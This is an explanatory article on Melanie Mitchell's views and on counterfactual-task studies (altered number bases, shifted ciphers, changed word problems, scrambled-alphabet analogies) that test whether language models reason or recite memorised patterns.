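# Melanie Mitchell and the counterfactual-task tests of whether language models reason or recite

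## What is the dispute about reasoning and recitation, and where does Melanie Mitchell stand?

Large language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic or logic into them, yet they answer many questions that people answer by reasoning, from school word problems to research mathematics.

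Researchers disagree about whether language models reason or recite. On one account, a model reasons by applying general procedures, such as a method of addition that works for any two numbers. On the other, it recites memorised answers or reuses solution patterns that fit only the familiar form of a task. Both accounts predict correct answers on familiar problems, so high scores on those problems don't show which account is right. Their predictions differ for problems unlike anything in the training text.

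Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies this question in experiments and writes about it for general readers. She received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990. Her website lists her work since then, including six books she wrote or edited, seven columns for *Science* and a newsletter on AI. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she traced her interest to reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in college. She sought out Hofstadter as her adviser and joined his group to study analogy through small puzzles, which she now also gives to language models.

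### What Mitchell means by reasoning

In a September 2023 newsletter post, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell treats "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction, induction, abduction (inferring the most likely explanation), analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. Reasoning typically requires abstraction, which means holding a rule or concept in a form general enough to apply to new cases. In her example, someone who can reason about addition can solve 23 + 37 and any other sum, and can quickly learn to add in other number bases once they learn about them.

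Mitchell argues that the answer matters for trust. If general reasoning has emerged in language models, that supports the claim that they are a step towards trustworthy general intelligence, but if they rely mainly on memorised patterns, they cannot be trusted with problems that differ enough from their training data. Her *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (February 2025) describes an older example of this danger, a network that had learned to play a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. Its performance collapsed after changes to the game that would hardly trouble a human player. The network had apparently never learned the concept of a paddle, and chose its moves from configurations of pixels specific to the original game.

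Mitchell grants in the 2023 post that people also reason better about familiar things than unfamiliar ones. She quotes Wu and colleagues (2023), who tested models on altered versions of familiar tasks, for the view that memorisation and reasoning lie on a continuum. The disagreement is then about how much of a model's skill remains when the problem changes. Mitchell argues that humans can at least sometimes reason independently of content, given time and an incentive. Whether language models can do the same "still needs to be systematically demonstrated".

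### Her position from 2023 to 2026

Mitchell's first *Science* column on the subject, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, was about tests. OpenAI had reported that its model GPT-4 scored highly on the bar exam and other standardised exams, and Mitchell (2023) gave three reasons for caution.

One was contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. OpenAI had searched its training data for the test questions, but with a method that misses near copies. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten published before its training data ended in 2021 and none out of ten published later. Mitchell's September post cites these figures from Horace He, an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, who had put them on Twitter. Unless the later problems were much harder, memorisation is the obvious explanation.

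Another was the shortcut, a surface pattern that yields correct answers without the ability a test is meant to measure. One image classifier recognised malignant skin tumours partly by the rulers doctors tend to lay beside them. A language system reached human level on a reasoning benchmark (a standard set of test questions) whose correct answers were more likely to contain certain words, such as "not".

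The remaining worry was robustness. A business-school professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question. Mitchell wrote a new question testing the same concept, and ChatGPT gave an incoherent reply. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question put to one model, and in the same column Mitchell quotes researchers who warn against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. The systematic experiments came from other work.

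*AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, November 2023) discusses a result that points the other way. Researchers generated 20 million sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello and trained a small network, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move. Without being given the rules or a picture of the board, the network learned to predict legal moves even in sequences it had never seen. The researchers then trained probes, simpler networks that decode another network's internal activity, to identify which squares held black pieces, which held white and which were empty. The probes succeeded, and by manipulating that activity the researchers also showed that OthelloGPT used this internal board to make its predictions. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce more than a store of memorised sequences. Mitchell accepted the result as a proof of principle for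 a very simple world. But she saw a chasm between it and the claim by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that such training teaches a network a model of the world and its people. She wrote that a humanlike grasp of Othello would also let the system adapt to new variations of the game, and left open whether existing methods would achieve this.

By then researchers had found that models gave better answers if they first wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. At first users prompted this by showing the model a worked example or adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models are language models trained further to produce long chains of thought on their own. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024.

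A month later, in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, Mitchell reviewed three studies of simple ciphers, word reversal and school word problems. She found no consensus, but much evidence that models "over-rely on memorized patterns". She declined to predict whether o1 would have the same problem. Some people more confident in the models objected that better prompts might fix the failures. Mitchell replied that when models did well on the original problems without special prompts, many people had cited this as proof of reasoning and had not asked for further tests of robustness. Others suspected that people would also struggle with the altered word problems. The study had no human participants, but Mitchell guessed that many people would stumble and could recover by thinking carefully.

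Mitchell discussed reasoning models in her March 2025 *Science* column, "Artificial intelligence learns to reason". In passages that the blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) reproduces, she explains that such a model may generate hundreds or thousands of steps, most of which the user never sees. It may also produce many chains of steps, have another model rate them, and return the best. She called the results on mathematics, science and coding tests "undeniably impressive", but said the models' robustness remained largely untested, especially on problems without clear answers or well-defined steps, which she thinks describes most real-world problems. She also observed that people mix memorised steps, rules of thumb and analogies with occasional deduction, which makes "real reasoning" a less demanding standard than it sounds.

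Mitchell conceded more in 2026. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that the speed of progress had surprised her and that she was no "AI hater". But she still thought language models lacked the internal models of the world that people use to deal with novelty. She told Quanta Magazine "I never would've dreamed it" about the current state of AI, and agreed that a model that connects two distant branches of mathematics to solve an open problem has done something creative.

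Between those interviews, Mitchell published the essay *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review (June 2026). She acknowledges AI systems' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and their help with long-standing research problems, but thinks their abilities remain "jagged", meaning that they excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. She argues that one skill does not predict another in AI systems as it often does in people. The studies she describes in support are older than the achievements she acknowledges. They concern a skin-lesion classifier from 2018, GPT-4, and word problems that Apple researchers gave to models in or before 2025. They show that the pattern existed, but not how far it extends to the newest models.

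Mitchell has also pointed out a difficulty for everyone in the dispute. When Quanta Magazine asked her whether models can now transfer what they know to new domains, she said she did not know how to talk about transfer for a system "trained on everything", especially in mathematics. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot say which problems are new to the model, and a researcher who wants an unfamiliar problem has to build one.

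### Do chains of thought show how a model reached its answer?

Reading a model's chain of thought can show whether it followed a general procedure only if the chain is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer. Mitchell doubted in 2023 that chains of thought were faithful, because training had taught models to write plausible text and nothing in that training required them to report their own workings accurately. In July 2026 she told Quanta Magazine, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that the method used by reasoning models works and improves results, but that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what goes on inside the model. She added that a lot of the text is not even useful and that "you can actually take it out."

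The experiments that Quanta Magazine describes give her good reason for her view. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. When the researchers trained the model only on correct chains, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. William Merrill and colleagues at New York University had shown in 2024 that meaningless strings of dots could serve in place of a readable chain. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in leading open models' chains had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.

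By the same measurement, 40% to 70% of the steps did have an effect. An unfaithful chain also does not prove recitation, because a network could carry out a general procedure internally while writing something irrelevant, much as a person may solve a problem correctly and explain it badly. But the experiments do show that a sensible-looking chain is not sufficient evidence of reasoning.

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the extra text makes a model more likely to hit on a useful pattern from its training, as a person might mumble to jog their memory. This would explain why dots sometimes suffice, and why progress has been fastest in mathematics and coding, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the outcome.

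### Performance, competence and the six principles

If neither the score nor the chain of thought can show whether a model reasons or recites, the test has to be designed to show it. Mitchell borrows a distinction from psychology and linguistics between performance, which is what a system does on a given test, and competence, which is the underlying ability. In the podcast with Quanta Magazine, she described a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution. The student answers that problem perfectly but fails on a slightly different version, which is performance without competence.

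A system can also have an ability and fail to show it. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Many later psychologists have argued that the infants do know, but poor memory or coordination keeps them from searching. Mitchell cites a parallel for machines in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her write-up of a lecture she gave in December 2025. Hu and Frank (2024) found that several small language models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, although the probabilities they assigned to sentences showed that they could tell the difference. Critics who treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing therefore make the same kind of mistake as enthusiasts who infer ability from every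 success.

Mitchell (2026), in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, an article in *AI Magazine*, draws on the methods by which psychologists study infants and animals, who cannot explain themselves either. The principles are:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
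3. Create new variations of test items, to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a result.
5. Consider performance and competence separately.
6. Analyse the types of failure, and embrace negative results.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and thinks AI researchers largely ignore it. She illustrates it with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Observers first suspected that the trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans succeeded even with the trainer away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time, and found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Neither change makes the arithmetic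 harder, so a horse that could calculate would still have answered correctly. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression, and he could still detect them when Pfungst tried to suppress his own.

A control experiment of this kind removes what a rival explanation depends on and keeps everything the supposed ability needs. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an equivalent in AI. A system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well. When researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, it could still answer them, because their wording gave the answers away.

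### The case for judging models by their results

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks much of this criticism is out of date. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that these results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also questioned the purpose of such work, saying that OpenAI is trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up science, and that discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away.

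The point about obsolete models is a good one. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in particular models, especially small open ones, may not carry over to the latest products. Bubeck's account of the Apple results is fairly easy to test, and he himself suggested that someone revisit them. He was less convincing on openness. He said that anyone could read the chain of thought behind OpenAI's 2026 solution of a famous geometry problem, but the company had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought since 2024, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic publishes theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot make the same step-by-step measurements on the strongest models as they do on open ones.

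Nathan Lambert argued in *The rise of reasoning machines* (June 2025) that individual failures cannot prove that reasoning is absent. This is a sound objection to the claim that language models cannot reason at all. It is a weaker objection to Mitchell's position, because she asks how far a model's successes extend to new problems, and failures are direct evidence on that question.

Mitchell agrees with Bubeck up to a point. Asked how much the hidden process matters, she said it depends, and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. It works by statistical associations that nobody understands, but biologists use it because the predictions seem to work. Mathematicians could use a reasoning model the same way, since they can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because in many uses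 of AI, people can't check the answer like this. A doctor who gave the skin-tumour classifier a photograph without a ruler would have had no warning that its usual accuracy no longer applied.

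## Do language models do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks?

The language models of 2023 did much worse when researchers changed the rules of tasks they could normally do. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) showed this on 11 tasks, from arithmetic to chess. Work on simple ciphers and school word problems found similar weaknesses. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 closed much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of the ciphers and word problems, but there is little evidence on newer models.

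### How a counterfactual task works

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w(x) whose value is the correct answer. Here x is the input, such as the sum 27 + 62, and w stands for the conditions, such as the number base. Ordinary tests vary x and keep w at its usual setting, which leaves the risk of contamination. Wu and colleagues vary w instead, comparing the default task, which uses the usual conditions, with counterfactual tasks, which change them.

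The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and writes nine as "10". In both bases, the procedure is to add each column from the right and carry when the total reaches the base. In base 9, the units, 7 + 2, make nine, leaving 0 and carrying 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so it again leaves 0 and carries 1. Someone who had only memorised that 27 + 62 is 89 would get the base-9 sum wrong.

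Wu and colleagues only needed conditions that were less common than the default, such as base 9. The conditions did not have to be absent from the training text. If a model has a general procedure and the two versions are equally hard, its scores on them should be similar. A large drop suggests that the model relies on something that works only under the usual conditions.

A model might also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer depends on the rule. For number bases, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9.

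### What the models scored

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. They ran most tasks both with and without asking the models for a chain of thought.

The arithmetic test had 1,000 two-digit additions in each base. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 100% right in base 10, 82.3% in base 8, 23.4% in base 9, 38.4% in base 11 and 63.0% in base 16. It passed at least 90% of the comprehension checks in every base, so it could usually count in base 9 even though it got most of the sums wrong. Claude's accuracy fell further, from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9. That result is harder to interpret, because Claude passed only 47.5% of the base-9 checks and may not have understood the rule.

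The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on all 11 tasks. GPT-4 used a chain of thought for every task except writing code, which Wu and colleagues tested only without one. Ranges show the lowest and highest scores across several changed conditions.

| Task | Changed condition | Default | Changed | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90.0–100 |
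| Running Python code | Lists indexed from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing Python code | Lists indexed from 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | no separate check |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English with a different word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
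| Drawing objects with code | Objects upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recalling notes of famous melodies | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

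The chess result is one of the clearest. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 scored barely higher than that when the knights and bishops were swapped. Yet it correctly answered every question about where those pieces now stood. The results for running code are less clear, because even the comprehension check required GPT-4 to work out what a short piece of code would print.

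### Why reasoning and reciting form a continuum

Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the models only recite, since scores under changed conditions stayed above chance on most tasks. In arithmetic, the researchers left out any sum with the same answer in base 10 and the changed base, so a model that recited base-10 answers would have scored zero. GPT-4 scored only 23.4% in base 9, but it could not have got those answers right by reciting memorised base-10 sums.

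Models that did better on a default task also usually did better on its changed version, and the guitar chords that were easier for GPT-4 in normal tuning were also easier for it in altered tunings. This suggests that the models used some of the same skill in both conditions. It also means that ordinary test scores are still informative, even if they overstate how far a skill extends.

GPT-4 showed signs of both reasoning and memory when adding longer numbers. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, its accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9, and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, since extra steps matter less if the model has memorised the answer.

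The models also tended to do better under more common conditions. They generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, which is popular.

Models that did well on the familiar version of a task did not always do well on an unfamiliar one. GPT-4 located objects correctly in 98% of rooms under the usual compass directions, but in only 9% when the directions were reversed. Guessing would have scored about 17%, so GPT-4 was probably making a systematic error, such as still using the usual directions. PaLM-2 scored 84% with the usual directions and 91% with the reversed ones.

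### Four objections

Wu and colleagues accept that models do better in base 10 than in base 9 because the training text contains far more base-10 sums. But they argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base. Some readers may find the result trivial, but it matters because if frequency has this much effect, a high score on a common task is weak evidence of a general ability.

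Another possible explanation is that the changed tasks are harder. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol. But base-8 sums are longer still, and GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 against 23.4% in base 9. Familiarity explains that difference much better than difficulty does. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for melodies. A musician naming a note in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

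Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse on the changed tasks under time pressure, but could adapt if they had time to think and revise. They did not test people, so the experiment cannot show that models generalise worse than people do. It can still show that GPT-4's skill at base-10 addition was not a general skill at addition.

Finally, Wu and colleagues tested whether better prompts would close the gap. They showed GPT-4 worked examples that added the numbers column by column. Sixteen examples raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9, and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. They emphasise that a gap remained in base 9 and that the gains were levelling off. But the examples removed about four-fifths of that gap, which means that much of GPT-4's original failure came from not using a procedure it could follow fairly well once shown. It still needed more help in the less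 familiar base, as a single example raised its accuracy to 97.3% in base 8 but only 48.1% in base 9.

The tests could also make models look better than they are. Some changed conditions surely appeared in the training text, and some allow a shortcut. In the logic task, for example, Wu and colleagues made premises false by swapping words, such as "headphones" for "dogs". A model could reverse the swap and solve the familiar version, which may be why GPT-4 still scored 82.7%.

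### Ciphers: counting and remembering

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The procedure is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13 is by far the most common online, because forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that, because language models are trained to predict the next word, they would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. As predicted, GPT-4 was significantly better at decoding text whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, the more common shift, than text shifted 2 places, although a shift of 2 takes less counting.

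Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, then tested all 25 shifts on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When it decoded one letter at a time, it averaged 32%. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and recovered as the shift approached 25. A shift of 25 is the same as one step in the other direction, so this pattern fits a model that counts along the alphabet by the shorter route and may make a mistake at each step. Prabhakar and colleagues call this noisy reasoning.

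But accuracy jumped at 13, the shift that takes the most steps, and they attribute the jump to memorisation. GPT-4 also sometimes counted in the wrong direction, which may have contributed to the jump because 13 is the only shift for which both directions give the same letter.

The chains of thought provide better evidence of memory. When the hidden word was a common one, GPT-4 wrote a faulty chain and still gave the right answer in 55 of 100 cases at shift 13, compared with 34 of 100 at shift 4. With nonsense strings, the figures were 19 and 1. At shift 13, GPT-4 seems to have had another way to get the answer that did not depend on its written steps.

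The likelihood of the answer mattered too. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the common words and 26% of the nonsense strings. Sometimes it "corrected" its own work. If the steps spelled out STAZ, for instance, it might answer STAY. This is a concrete case of an unfaithful chain of thought. The chain was still useful, though. When the researchers had GPT-4 write an asterisk instead of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell back to roughly what it had been without a chain. (In the 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain, the models had been through training for that purpose.)

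GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. So it could do the arithmetic the cipher requires, but did not apply it reliably to the alphabet.

### School word problems

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They generated 50 versions of each question, with new names and numbers but the same rules and solution steps. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

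Researchers disagree about how much these drops mean. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as fixed, but Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that those scores rest on only 100 questions and are themselves uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice but concede that the drops are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions.

Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% on problems with such additions. Phi-3-mini, another small Microsoft model, scored 80.7% with only the names and numbers changed and 18.0% with an irrelevant fact added.

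Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns and do not reason formally. Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a habit learned from problems in which every number matters. But pupils may learn the same habit, and some of the questions are worded in a way that makes the mistake easy. One is about how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably assume that the donation is meant to affect the answer.

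### How reasoning models do on these tests

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the earlier work on ciphers and similar tasks, this time using o1-preview, the first public version of o1. Earlier models had done much worse on the rare versions of at least some tasks than on the common ones, but o1-preview scored about the same on both. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9%.

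Scores were so close to 100% that a small difference could not have shown up, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the answers were less likely text, it was also better at decoding ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places than ciphers that shift each letter by 12. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

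OpenAI disclosed the length of o1's hidden chains of thought. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 wrote far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. So the rare versions took more work, but this isn't evidence of recitation, because a person who knows how to form an acronym from second letters would probably also do it more slowly than from first letters.

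The results on word problems are similar. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that o1-preview scored 96.0% on the 100 original questions and 92.7% with new names and numbers. When they added two relevant conditions to the problems, o1-preview still scored 94.0%, while Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 41.8%. Adding irrelevant facts lowered o1-preview's score to 77.4%, a substantial drop, though still clearly better than GPT-4o's 63.1%. These results are more than two years old.

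The closest later results on Wu and colleagues' own tasks come from two studies that changed the test. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the number-base problems in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, a broader study of cause and effect. GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 80.9 on F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's in 2023, because they use F1 and because the models had to work within a diagram of causes and effects. Yang and colleagues also give no matching score for base 10, so their results cannot show whether changing the base caused a drop.

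In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models with publicly available weights on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7. The numbers had one to ten digits, and each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the worst of the four combinations, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. Multiplication is harder than addition, so the change of base accounts for only part of that difference. But base 7 has a smaller multiplication table than base 10, so it is difficult to attribute the extra failures to harder arithmetic.

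The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, so it could evidently find the right answer in an unfamiliar base, but not reliably. The largest of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results do not show how much accuracy the best models still lose when the base changes.

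## Do language models solve analogies when the alphabet is unfamiliar?

Several studies of analogy have compared people with models on changed tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues did not test people. On simple puzzles about the order of letters, a scrambled alphabet made OpenAI's GPT models much less accurate, while people did about as well as before. The researchers agree that the models' accuracy fell but disagree about whether the models were bad at analogy or only at counting. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier.

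### Letter strings and Copycat

If "abc" changes to "abd", what does "ijk" change to? Most people answer "ijl", because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Someone who took the rule to be "replace the last letter with d" would answer "ijd". Letter-string analogies like this one have no single correct answer, but people generally agree on which answer is best.

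Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s, and he and Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. Copycat made some choices at random, so it could give different answers to the same puzzle on different runs. They wanted to study analogy with as little specialist knowledge as possible, and the puzzles require little more than knowing the order of the alphabet.

Letter-string analogies require abstraction because a solver has to describe how "abc" changed in terms general enough to fit another string, and sometimes has to stretch that description. If the new string is "iijjkk", the natural answer is "iijjll", which treats the last pair of letters as if it were a single last letter.

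### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most kinds of analogy tested. The tests were "zero-shot", meaning GPT-3 had no training on the task.

On letter strings, GPT-3 was more accurate on average than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with the last entry missing. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 _, the answer is 6. Webb and colleagues invented this format, so GPT-3 could not have seen it in training. The students were clearly better at matching stories with the same causal structure, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a first test.

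GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of letter-string problem. GPT-3 could also apply a rule from letters to words. Given that "abc" changes to "abd", it changed "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that it had "a very general capacity" to find patterns of relations and extend them to new problems. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with publicly available weights. They confirmed the results on matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not outperform people on letter strings.

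### What happened when the alphabet changed

Hodel and West (2024) objected in *Response*, a reply first posted in 2023, that nobody could rule out contamination. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that a number of web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. So Hodel and West made up a scrambled alphabet, beginning x y l k w, and printed it above each puzzle.

In this alphabet, "xyl" changes to "xyk" because k is the next letter after l. By the same rule, "ylk" changes to "ylw" because w is the next letter after k. The ordinary alphabet would give the wrong answer, because there l follows k.

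Hodel and West also increased the step from one letter to two, so that "xylk" changed to "xylb". With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. Its accuracy held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order, which only require deleting or rearranging the given letters. The 121 students who took the same test at the University of Washington did about as well as on the original puzzles. Webb had expected the changes to make the puzzles much harder for people too.

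Mitchell and Martha Lewis, then at the University of Bristol, ran a larger comparison in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They found that people's accuracy stayed high on changed alphabets, while the accuracy of three GPT models fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell added more tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025.

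To test letter-string analogies in the fuller study, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and gave each 14 puzzles. They gave the same kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, some an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and some an invented "alphabet" of symbols. The puzzles also varied in how many complications, such as doubled letters or reversed order, separated the example from the new string. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the alphabets.

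| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On puzzles without complications, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. This contrast was weaker on puzzles with complications. People's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbol puzzles with one complication, and with three complications both people and models did badly in every alphabet. The study is therefore good evidence that people can apply a simple rule to a new alphabet, but it does not show that they can do this with complex rules.

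Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices in two ways. When they replaced the digits with symbols, accuracy hardly changed for people or models. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% and GPT-3.5's from 81.3% to 48.0%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%.

The third test used 18 sets of stories. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to find out, cannot reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out and cannot afford them. In the wrong answer, she wants the records, cannot afford them, then decides that they are probably boring. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the matching story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded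 the matching stories so that they no longer resembled the originals sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%. With only 18 sets of stories, the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

### The reply: the models could not count

Webb and his co-authors answered their critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). They argue that to solve analogies in a scrambled alphabet, a model must convert letters into positions in a list. This requires counting, which language models are known to do badly, so a model might understand the analogy but still fail because it miscounts. They cite the same study by Hu and Frank that Mitchell uses to separate performance from competence.

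To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The code looked up each letter's position. In the example above, "xyl" and "xyk" become 1 2 3 and 1 2 4, and "ylk" becomes 2 3 4. The answer is then 2 3 5, which translates back to "ylw".

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but solved 21.7% of the puzzles when it couldn't. When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to use code, it solved 22.5%, so the code was responsible for the improvement. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people. In a separate test, GPT-4 gave the correct distance between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

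GPT-4's mistakes also looked more like people's when it could run code. Of its wrong answers, 38% followed some other valid rule, such as swapping two letters instead of sorting them all. The figure was 22% for GPT-4 without code and 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

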